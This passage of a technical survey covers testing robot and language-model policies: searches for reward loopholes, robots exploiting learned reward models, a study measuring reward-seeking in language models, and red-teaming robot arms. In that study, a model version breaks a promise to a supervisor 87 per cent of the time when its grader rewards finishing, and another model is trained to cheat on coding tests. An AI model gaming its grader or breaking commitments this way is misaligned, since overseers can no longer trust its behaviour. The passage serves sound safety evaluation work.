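The adversary's problem is provably equivalent to ordinary reinforcement learning with a different reward, an estimate of the simulator's error at each step. Any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can therefore search for exploits. In experiments on simple control tasks, this approach reduced prediction errors in the regions that mattered for control by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2.

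A tester could look for reward loopholes in a similar way, by training an agent on the proxy reward minus the true reward. The two rewards would need to be on comparable scales, or the larger one would dominate. The tester should also require a high proxy score. Otherwise the agent might find a policy that scores moderately badly on the proxy and terribly on the true reward, which ordinary training would be unlikely to produce.

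### Robots trained on learned reward models

Writing a reward for a task such as tidying a kitchen is difficult, so developers increasingly use learned reward models, which score a video of the robot against a written instruction. Skalse and colleagues describe an early failure in which a robot that was supposed to grasp an object instead moved between the object and the camera, which tricked its reward model. A reward model that makes occasional mistakes on ordinary videos can make many more when a policy learns to produce the videos it scores wrongly.

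In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to open the middle one of several drawers, using scores from a reward model called Robometer. The arm got better at the task, but it also opened the wrong drawer more often. The researchers detected this from the simulator's record of joint positions and contacts, which the reward model never received. They then ran the policies on a real Franka arm, with 120 trials for each row of real-arm results in the paper's table.

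| Reward used in training | Success, simulated | Wrong drawer, simulated | Success, real | Wrong drawer, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 17.2% | 14.1% | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 27.4% | 25.0% | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| RoboReward-8B | 23.1% | 25.7% | – | – |
| The simulator's own record of success | 31.1% | 15.7% | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Robometer on edited images | 31.3% | 16.0% | 18.3% | 10.8% |

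A developer who tracked only the success rate would have concluded that the reward model worked. Its accuracy also looked good, since it scored a random success above a random failure 85 per cent of the time. But most failures were easy to recognise because the robot achieved little in them. The model scored a random success above a random wrong-drawer run only 54 per cent of the time, which is close to guessing.

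The training method explains why both outcomes became more common. It rewards high scores but penalises large changes from the starting policy. In the ideal case, it multiplies the frequency of each outcome by $e^{\text{score}/\beta}$, where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty, and rescales the results to add up to 100 per cent. In an example with $\beta = 0.5$, 17 per cent of runs initially succeed and score 0.8, 14 per cent open the wrong drawer and score 0.75, and the other 69 per cent score 0.2. Training raises successes to 34 per cent and wrong drawers to 25 per cent. Wrong drawers become more common even though the reward model ranks the outcomes correctly, because they still score far above the typical run.

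This suggests a test that needs no training. The tester runs the starting policy, groups the runs by outcome and checks whether any bad outcome scores higher than the runs it could replace. Luo and colleagues used this test to predict which of three arrangements of blocks would cause trouble in a stacking task. Training raised the share of runs that stacked the wrong block from 20 to 69 per cent in that arrangement, and did not raise that share in the other two.

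The fix in the last row of the table uses the same idea. The researchers redrew each video with every object not mentioned in the instruction back in its original place, then had Robometer score it again. In the redrawn videos, opening the wrong drawer no longer looked like progress.

*RoboReward* (Lee and Wagenmaker, 2026) had already reported that real robots learned better with RoboReward-8B, the other learned reward in the table, than with Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, though not as well as with rewards from people. Learning can evidently improve on average even as specific mistakes become more numerous.

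Testers can also apply metamorphic testing to the reward model instead of the policy, which doesn't require training a robot. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) found that rewording an instruction can make reward models give contradictory scores to the same robot run.

### Changing what a language model believes about its grader

A language model can also learn to pursue whatever earns reward from its grader, the program or model that scores its answers. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, such a model behaves just like one that pursues the developers' aims.

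In July 2026, researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI published a way to separate the two. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, trained two copies of a model on invented documents, such as news articles and academic papers. One copy's documents implied that the grader rewarded a certain behaviour $f$ while the developers preferred the opposite, and the other copy's documents reversed the two preferences. Their shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), defines the result as

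$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate of } f \text{ if the grader prefers it} - \text{rate of } f \text{ if the developers prefer it}$$

A positive gap means that the model favours what the grader rewards. The researchers tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. In one task, the model had promised a supervisor not to use a tool it needed to finish the job. A late version broke the promise 87 per cent of the time when its documents implied that the grader rewarded finishing the job, and 9 per cent when they implied that it rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent.

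The researchers used documents rather than a statement in the prompt because models may recognise the statement as a test. They checked the method on gpt-oss-120b, an open model, and on a version of it that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on coding tests. On one coding habit, the gap was 33 points for the original model and 86 points for the cheating version.

This test requires a policy that can process language. A walking robot that receives 48 sensor readings cannot learn from a document what its reward was, and it may have no internal representation of a grader. The closest equivalent is to move a cue, as in CoinRun. In both methods, testers separate two things that coincided during training and observe which one the agent follows, but with a control policy they must separate them physically or in a simulator. A vision-language-action model accepts written instructions, but that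 alone does not show that it has beliefs about how it was scored.

### Who checks the true score?

All of these tests need a trusted measure of the true objective. Pan's group wrote both the proxy and the true rewards, and the CoinRun researchers knew that the coin was the goal. In real projects, developers train on a proxy because the true objective is hard to measure accurately.

Testing needs far fewer measurements than training, so people can do some of the checking themselves. Each of Luo's training runs used 5,040 simulated episodes, while the hardware comparison used 120 trials per reward. A person could watch 120 trials and notice that the robot was opening the wrong drawer. But even if no such failures appeared in 120 trials, the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on their rate would be about 2.5 per cent, so testers could still miss a rare exploit.

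Developers also have to avoid using the hidden measure during development. If a developer trains 50 policies and keeps the one with the best hidden score, that choice favours policies that the measure mistakenly scores too high. A second measure, held back until the developer has chosen, gives a fairer result.

Pan's insulin example has no such remedy, because a patient worried about cost and a doctor worried about risk would judge the same policy differently. A test can show that the policy fails either standard, but someone still has to decide which standard it should meet.

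## Can a robot policy be tested without running it on the robot?

A robot policy can be tested only in part without running it on the robot. Testers can edit camera images, generate video of the robot at work or run the policy in a physics simulator, and each has predicted failures that later occurred on real robots. These methods also miss some failures and predict others that don't occur, so testers still need some hardware trials to learn how far to trust the results.

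### Why hardware tests are slow

Someone has to watch every trial on a real robot and put the objects back afterwards. *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites 100 hours of human work for 2,500 trials of a robot policy called OpenVLA, or 2.4 minutes per trial. At that speed, the 3,000 runs without a failure needed to show that a policy fails less than once in 1,000 runs would take 120 hours, for one task in one setting. The objects also never return to exactly the same positions, so two policies don't face quite the same test.

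Some trials are too dangerous to run, such as testing whether a robot would grab a person's hand. Physics simulators remove the danger, but a policy that uses cameras needs simulated images that look real, and building such a simulator for a new setting can take months.

*World Model for Robot Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes two main kinds of camera-based policy. Visuomotor policies are fairly small networks that turn images and joint readings into movements, usually for a specific task. Vision-language-action models are large vision-language models trained further on recordings of robots. Both kinds usually learn by imitating demonstrations rather than from a reward, but a tester can treat either as a frozen policy. General-purpose models can now control robots directly too, though *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026), an evaluation of GPT-6 Astra, notes that their reliability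 varies between tasks.

Cameras add many ways for a policy to fail. A colour image of 640 by 480 pixels contains 921,600 numbers, while the simple walking policy takes only 48 as input. A new lamp or tablecloth changes a large share of the image's numbers without making the task harder for a person. A policy that follows instructions can also move well but pick up the wrong object.

### Predicting failures from edited images

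In *Predictive Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tried to predict which scene changes would make a robot arm fail, without running the arm in the changed scenes. They start with camera images from the beginning of ordinary runs. An image-editing model changes one factor at a time, following an instruction such as "add a person close to the table". It makes four versions of each image, and a vision-language model picks the best or rejects them all.

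The tester then feeds the edited images to the policy and records its internal representation of each one, a long list of numbers $\phi(o)$. The anomaly score measures how far this is from the nearest representation of a familiar image $o_i$:

$$s(o) = \min_i \left(1 - \frac{\phi(o) \cdot \phi(o_i)}{\lVert \phi(o) \rVert \, \lVert \phi(o_i) \rVert}\right)$$

The score is 0 if the two lists point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles. In the experiments, the researchers averaged the distances to the nearest 5 or 10 familiar images instead of using only the closest.

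An image counts as anomalous if its score exceeds a threshold $\tau$. If the policy normally succeeds at a rate $R$, and the tester has $n$ ordinary images that were not used in training, then

$$\tau = \text{the } \lceil (n+1)R \rceil\text{-th smallest score among the } n \text{ images}$$

$$\text{predicted success} = 1 - \text{share of edited images with } s(o) > \tau$$

Suppose the policy normally succeeds 65 per cent of the time and the tester has 100 ordinary images. The threshold is the 66th smallest score, so about a third of ordinary images count as anomalous, matching the normal failure rate. If 90 of 100 edited images exceed the threshold, the predicted success rate is 10 per cent.

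The threshold makes the two rates match in ordinary conditions, but the robot may not fail on the particular images that look anomalous. The method therefore needed a check on hardware.

### The hardware check

Majumdar's group tested two policies that grasp objects from a table, each with a normal success rate of about 65 per cent. They ran each policy at least 20 times in each of twelve conditions, for more than 500 trials in all. The conditions were three colours of lighting, three table colours, four distracting objects, a person standing nearby and a different table height.

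| | Hybrid policy | Standard diffusion policy |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in predicted success rate | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| Rank correlation between predicted and real results | 0.8 | 0.7 |

The method correctly predicted that changing the table height would affect the hybrid policy much more than having a person close to the table. A change of a few centimetres cut the policy's success rate from about 65 to about 10 per cent, while the person had almost no effect. The opposite might have seemed more likely, because the training data included many object positions.

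The error of 0.10 is close to the best this check could have shown. With 20 trials per condition and a true success rate of 50 per cent, even a perfect prediction would differ from the measured rate by about 0.09 on average. The error of 0.19 is harder to explain by chance alone.

The researchers also ran the anomaly detector on real images from the changed scenes. The average errors were 0.20 and 0.21, no better than with edited images, so unrealistic editing was probably not the main source of error. However, this test used only about 20 real images per condition instead of 100.

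They then collected about an hour of new demonstrations in each of the three conditions where the hybrid policy was predicted to do worst: blue lighting, a blue table and the changed table height. Further training on the old and new data together raised success in these conditions two- to sevenfold. Success also rose two- to fivefold under other colours of lighting and table, for which they had collected no new data. They did not compare these demonstrations with three hours from randomly chosen conditions, so some of the gain may come from more varied data.

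The method can find only changes that are visible in the first image. It would miss a box that looks the same but weighs more, and it can't follow a mistake that develops halfway through a run. The tester also has to think of each factor in advance.

### Running the policy inside generated video

A video world model can follow a whole run. It predicts what the cameras will show after each movement, and the policy reacts to the predicted images:

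$$a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid \hat{o}_t, l) \qquad\qquad \hat{o}_{t+1} \sim M(\cdot \mid \hat{o}_0, \dots, \hat{o}_t,\; a_0, \dots, a_t)$$

Here $l$ is the written instruction, $M$ is the world model and $\hat{o}_t$ is the image at step $t$. No image after the first comes from a real camera, and the first may not either. An error in a later image can change the policy's next action, which changes every image after it.

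Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) applied this to vision-language-action models that control a two-armed robot. The researchers fine-tuned the video generator Veo 2 on robot recordings to turn a sequence of robot poses into matching video from four cameras. Each run lasted eight seconds, and people judged whether the robot had succeeded.

The researchers created unfamiliar scenes by changing the overhead camera's view with an image editor and filling in the other three views with another version of Veo. They added a coloured cloth, a small toy, a large toy or a new object for the robot to handle. They then rebuilt these scenes in the laboratory as closely as they could. Across these and ordinary scenes, they ran more than 1,600 real trials with eight versions of the policy.

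Errors in ranking were measured with a score called mean maximum rank violation. Suppose three policies really succeed 70, 60 and 30 per cent of the time, but the world model predicts 40, 45 and 10 per cent. The model ranks the third policy correctly but swaps the first two, whose real success rates differ by 0.10. The first two policies therefore score 0.10 each and the third scores 0, which gives an average of about 0.07.

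Comparing the four kinds of change for the researchers' best policy gave a score of 0.06. The world model correctly predicted that a new object would do the most harm, followed by a new background. The correlation between predicted and real success rates was 0.86, which is uncertain with so few points. The predicted success rates were too low, so a tester could use them to compare policies or conditions but not to estimate how often a policy would fail.

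The videos also helped explain failures. When told to put a pink brush in a bowl, the robot reached for a more familiar banana instead.

### A hand next to the block

The Veo researchers also looked for dangerous behaviour. They generated scenes with a hazard and a vague request, then kept only those in which the danger depended on both the image and the request. They left out obviously unsafe requests, such as pouring bleach on an electronic device, because a filter could reject these without running the policy.

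In one generated scene, a person's hand was near a red block. When told "Quick, grab the red block!", the robot moved towards the block and touched the hand. In another, it closed a laptop without first removing a pair of scissors, which could have broken the screen. When the researchers recreated both scenes with props, the real robot behaved the same way.

Like the fall that Shi's group reproduced on a real walking robot, these cases show that a search without hardware can find real failures. But the study does not give the share of predicted hazards the researchers could reproduce, so the false alarm rate is unknown.

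### Searching for object shapes

The Veo researchers chose their changes in advance. Goel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation*, used a search to find object shapes that make a robot fail. A vision-language model or a person marks points on a digital object that the program may move, and other points stay fixed. The program then works as follows:

1. It moves some of the points at random and bends the rest of the surface smoothly to fit.
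2. It runs the frozen policy on each new shape many times in a physics simulator.
3. It keeps the shapes with the lowest success rates, changes them slightly and repeats.

For 22 household objects, the search cut a grasping policy's success rate by 76 per cent on average, relative to its rate on the normal shapes. The reduction was still 58 per cent when the search could move the points only a limited distance.

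The researchers then 3D-printed two altered USB plugs and tested a policy that inserts them into a socket, with 40 trials per shape.

| | Success in simulation | Success on the real arm |
|---|---|---|
| Normal plug | 96% | 90% |
| Altered plug A | 25% | 22.5% |
| Altered plug B | 45% | 55% |
| Plug A, after training on it | 88% | 90% |
| Plug B, after training on it | 94% | 82.5% |

The match was close partly because the policy received positions rather than camera images, so the simulator did not need to look realistic. In a separate test of a grasping policy, the success rate on a real arm fell from 80 to 30 per cent with an altered mustard bottle and from 90 to 35 per cent with an altered screwdriver.

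Retraining also showed that the failures with the plugs were avoidable, since another policy could insert the same shapes. But the retrained policies were tested only on the shapes they had trained on, so a new search might find other shapes they can't insert.

### Placing a hazard in the robot's path

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RedVLA*, searched for dangerous scenes instead. They leave the instruction and the rest of the scene alone and add one hazardous or fragile object. A first run without the object shows where the gripper travels and where it closes. The program places the object in one of these areas and runs the policy again. If nothing unsafe happens, it moves the object closer to the gripper's path:

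$$p_{k+1} = p_k + \alpha \, \frac{x^* - p_k}{\lVert x^* - p_k \rVert}$$

Here $p_k$ is the object's position and $\alpha$ is normally one centimetre. For a collision, $x^*$ is the point where the gripper came closest to the object. For an unwanted grasp, it is the nearest place where the gripper closed. The program makes at most ten such moves and rejects positions where objects would overlap. The original task must also remain possible.

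The researchers tested six vision-language-action models in simulation. The intended unsafe event occurred in 65 per cent of runs with OpenVLA, the weakest model, and in 95.5 per cent with the strongest, $\pi_{0.5}$. The models were usually still working on the task when it happened, so the object had not simply stopped them from functioning.

OpenVLA was not usefully safer than the other models. Its rate of unsafe events was above 90 per cent, like theirs, for hazards that a single movement could trigger. The rate was much lower, at 23 to 28 per cent, only when one event had to follow another, probably because OpenVLA often failed before reaching the second event. An improved version completed 97 per cent of ordinary tasks, up from 76.5 per cent, but its rate of unsafe events rose to 90.5 per cent.

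In tests on a real robot arm, the researchers also laid a knife on the target object and put cups in the arm's path. Unsafe events occurred in more than 80 per cent of trials, with ten trials per task. This confirms that real robots make the same kind of mistake. However, the researchers don't report copying individual scenes from the simulator, so these trials are weaker evidence about its accuracy than the test with printed plugs. None of these rates measures how often a robot would meet such a hazard in a real kitchen.

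As a defence, the researchers trained a small network to detect danger from the policy's internal representations and stop the robot. It cut the rate of unsafe events from 91 to 31 per cent on tasks like those in its training data, and from 98 to 47 per cent on new tasks. It also stopped some harmless runs, which lowered success on ordinary tasks by 4 and 10 percentage points.

### What written instructions add

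Part of a vision-language-action model's input is text, which testers can read and write as they can with a chatbot. The Veo study included misspelled instructions, instructions in Spanish, and longer or vaguer versions of the same request. Majumdar and colleagues describe earlier searches for instructions that a robot handles badly, and attacks that use prompts to override a robot's safety rules.

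Instructions also make some failures easier to recognise. If someone asks for the brush and the robot reaches for the banana, an observer can see the mistake without knowing what the motor commands should have been. Valle's group relied on this in their metamorphic tests.

But the images and motor commands remain unreadable, and a test that changes only the words can't find a failure caused by the scene. "Grab the red block" is a harmless request unless someone's hand is next to the block. In the *RedVLA* experiments, the instruction was the same with and without the knife. A filter that reads only the text would have approved it both times, and rewording the instruction in the original scene would not have revealed the problem. The policy that inserts plugs receives no written instruction, so there are no words to change.

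### Do generated worlds hide failures?

A generated video is useful for testing only if it ends in the same success or failure as the real run would have. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of ways to judge robots' behaviour, calls this outcome preservation. There is good reason to doubt that world models preserve outcomes, because developers train them mostly on recordings of successful tasks. The models may therefore learn that a gripper approaching a cup usually ends up holding it.

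Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026) suggest in *MiraBench* that a world model in effect multiplies how likely an outcome looks from the scene by how well it fits the robot's actions. Suppose a robot is trying to lift a cup, and the scene alone makes success nine times as likely as failure. But the gripper closes too loosely, which fits failure three times as well as success. Success still comes out three times as likely as failure, so 75 per cent of the model's videos show the robot lifting the cup.

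To test for this, Yang's group altered normally successful actions so that they should fail, for example by releasing the object early. Among the six model configurations that received exact robot movements, none preserved the failure more than half the time, and the lowest score was 12.8 per cent. A small model called DreamDojo scored 48.7 per cent, but it completed only 14 per cent of ordinary tasks, so it rarely showed success even when the actions were unaltered. After further training on one robot's recordings, it completed 92 per cent of ordinary tasks, but its score for preserving failures fell to 23.1 per cent, and larger versions did no better.

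An automated judge can also hide failures by scoring the robot too high. In *RoboWorld* (2026), objects sometimes broke up or changed shape after the robot touched them. The judge caught some of these errors, but on about 100 sampled videos it scored the robot about one point higher than people did. It gave high scores to several videos in which almost nothing had moved.

### Do they also invent failures?

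*WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) ran the same policies from the same starting scenes in seven world models and in physics simulators, and found errors in both directions.

| Test | Physics simulator | World models |
|---|---|---|
| Turn a bottle a further 20 degrees | Success falls from 100% to 0% | Four predict a rise, one no change, two a fall of 20 points |
| Pick up the soup (three policies) | Fails in 18%, 36% and 26% of runs | DreamDojo: fails in 100%, 100% and 98% |
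| Arrange blocks by size | 66% of runs fail at grasping the small block, 16% at placing | DreamDojo: 6% at grasping it, 46% at placing |

A developer who relied on the last result would try to improve how the robot places blocks, when the real problem was picking one up.

The researchers also chose 60 pairs of similar scenes between which a policy's success rate changed sharply. The world models understated the change in 95.2 per cent of comparisons. A model that predicts failure in both scenes also understates the change, so this figure is not the rate at which the models hid failures. The pairs were also unusually difficult, because they were chosen for their sharp changes.

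Chance does not explain the world models' errors. When the researchers reran the physics simulator with new random seeds, the policies' success rates had a correlation of 0.94 with those from the original runs. The best world model reached 0.60. For the stage at which each policy failed, the simulator reruns scored 0.90, and no world model scored above 0.10.

A world model that is good for one task may not suit another. The researchers compared six world models with a real G1 humanoid. The model that best predicted how different policies failed at sweeping up rubbish had a correlation of 0.51 with the real results on that task, but −0.21 when the robot collected clothes.

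These results are consistent with the Veo study, which tested a different world model on eight-second tasks and mainly compared success rates. Ranking policies is easier than predicting how each one fails. Better training may also make world models more accurate. *DreamTrue* (2026) found that world models often showed robots completing tasks after failed grasps. Further training cut the average error in predicted success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points, measured against a physics simulator rather than a real robot.

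*GigaWorld-1*, which studied 324,000 generated video segments, found that confidence in a test using generated video depends more on whether the video keeps following the robot's actions over a long run than on how realistic it looks.

### What evidence would settle it?

The most direct check is to run the same policy from the same starting scene in the world model and on the robot, then count the failures that occur only in the model and those that occur only on the robot. Reproducing only the predicted failures, as in the examples with the hand and the laptop, can reveal the first kind but not the second. To find the second kind, testers also have to run some scenes in which the world model predicted success. They should repeat some real trials as well, since a robot can succeed once and fail the next time from almost the same position.

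Testers can then use the paired runs to correct the world model's estimate. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) does this with a statistical method called prediction-powered inference. In its simplest form, the estimate is

$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{j=1}^{N} f_j + \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} (y_i - f_i)$$

where $f$ is 1 for a predicted success and 0 for a predicted failure, and $y$ is the real result. The first part is the average over many simulated runs, and the second corrects it with a few paired ones.

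Suppose a policy succeeds in 80 per cent of 1,000 runs generated by the world model. In 50 other scenes, chosen at random, the model predicts 41 successes (82 per cent) but the robot achieves 35 (70 per cent). Subtracting the 12-point difference from the original 80 per cent gives a corrected estimate of 68 per cent.

How much the generated runs help depends on how often generated and real results disagree. If the only disagreements are six hidden failures, the 95 per cent margin of error is about 9 points, compared with 13 for the 50 real trials alone. If there are eight hidden failures and two invented ones, the correction is the same but the margin is 12 points, so the 1,000 generated runs add almost no precision.

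The correction works for an average success rate. It does little to detect a rare failure that never occurs in the world model, because that failure probably wouldn't occur in 50 random trials on the robot either.
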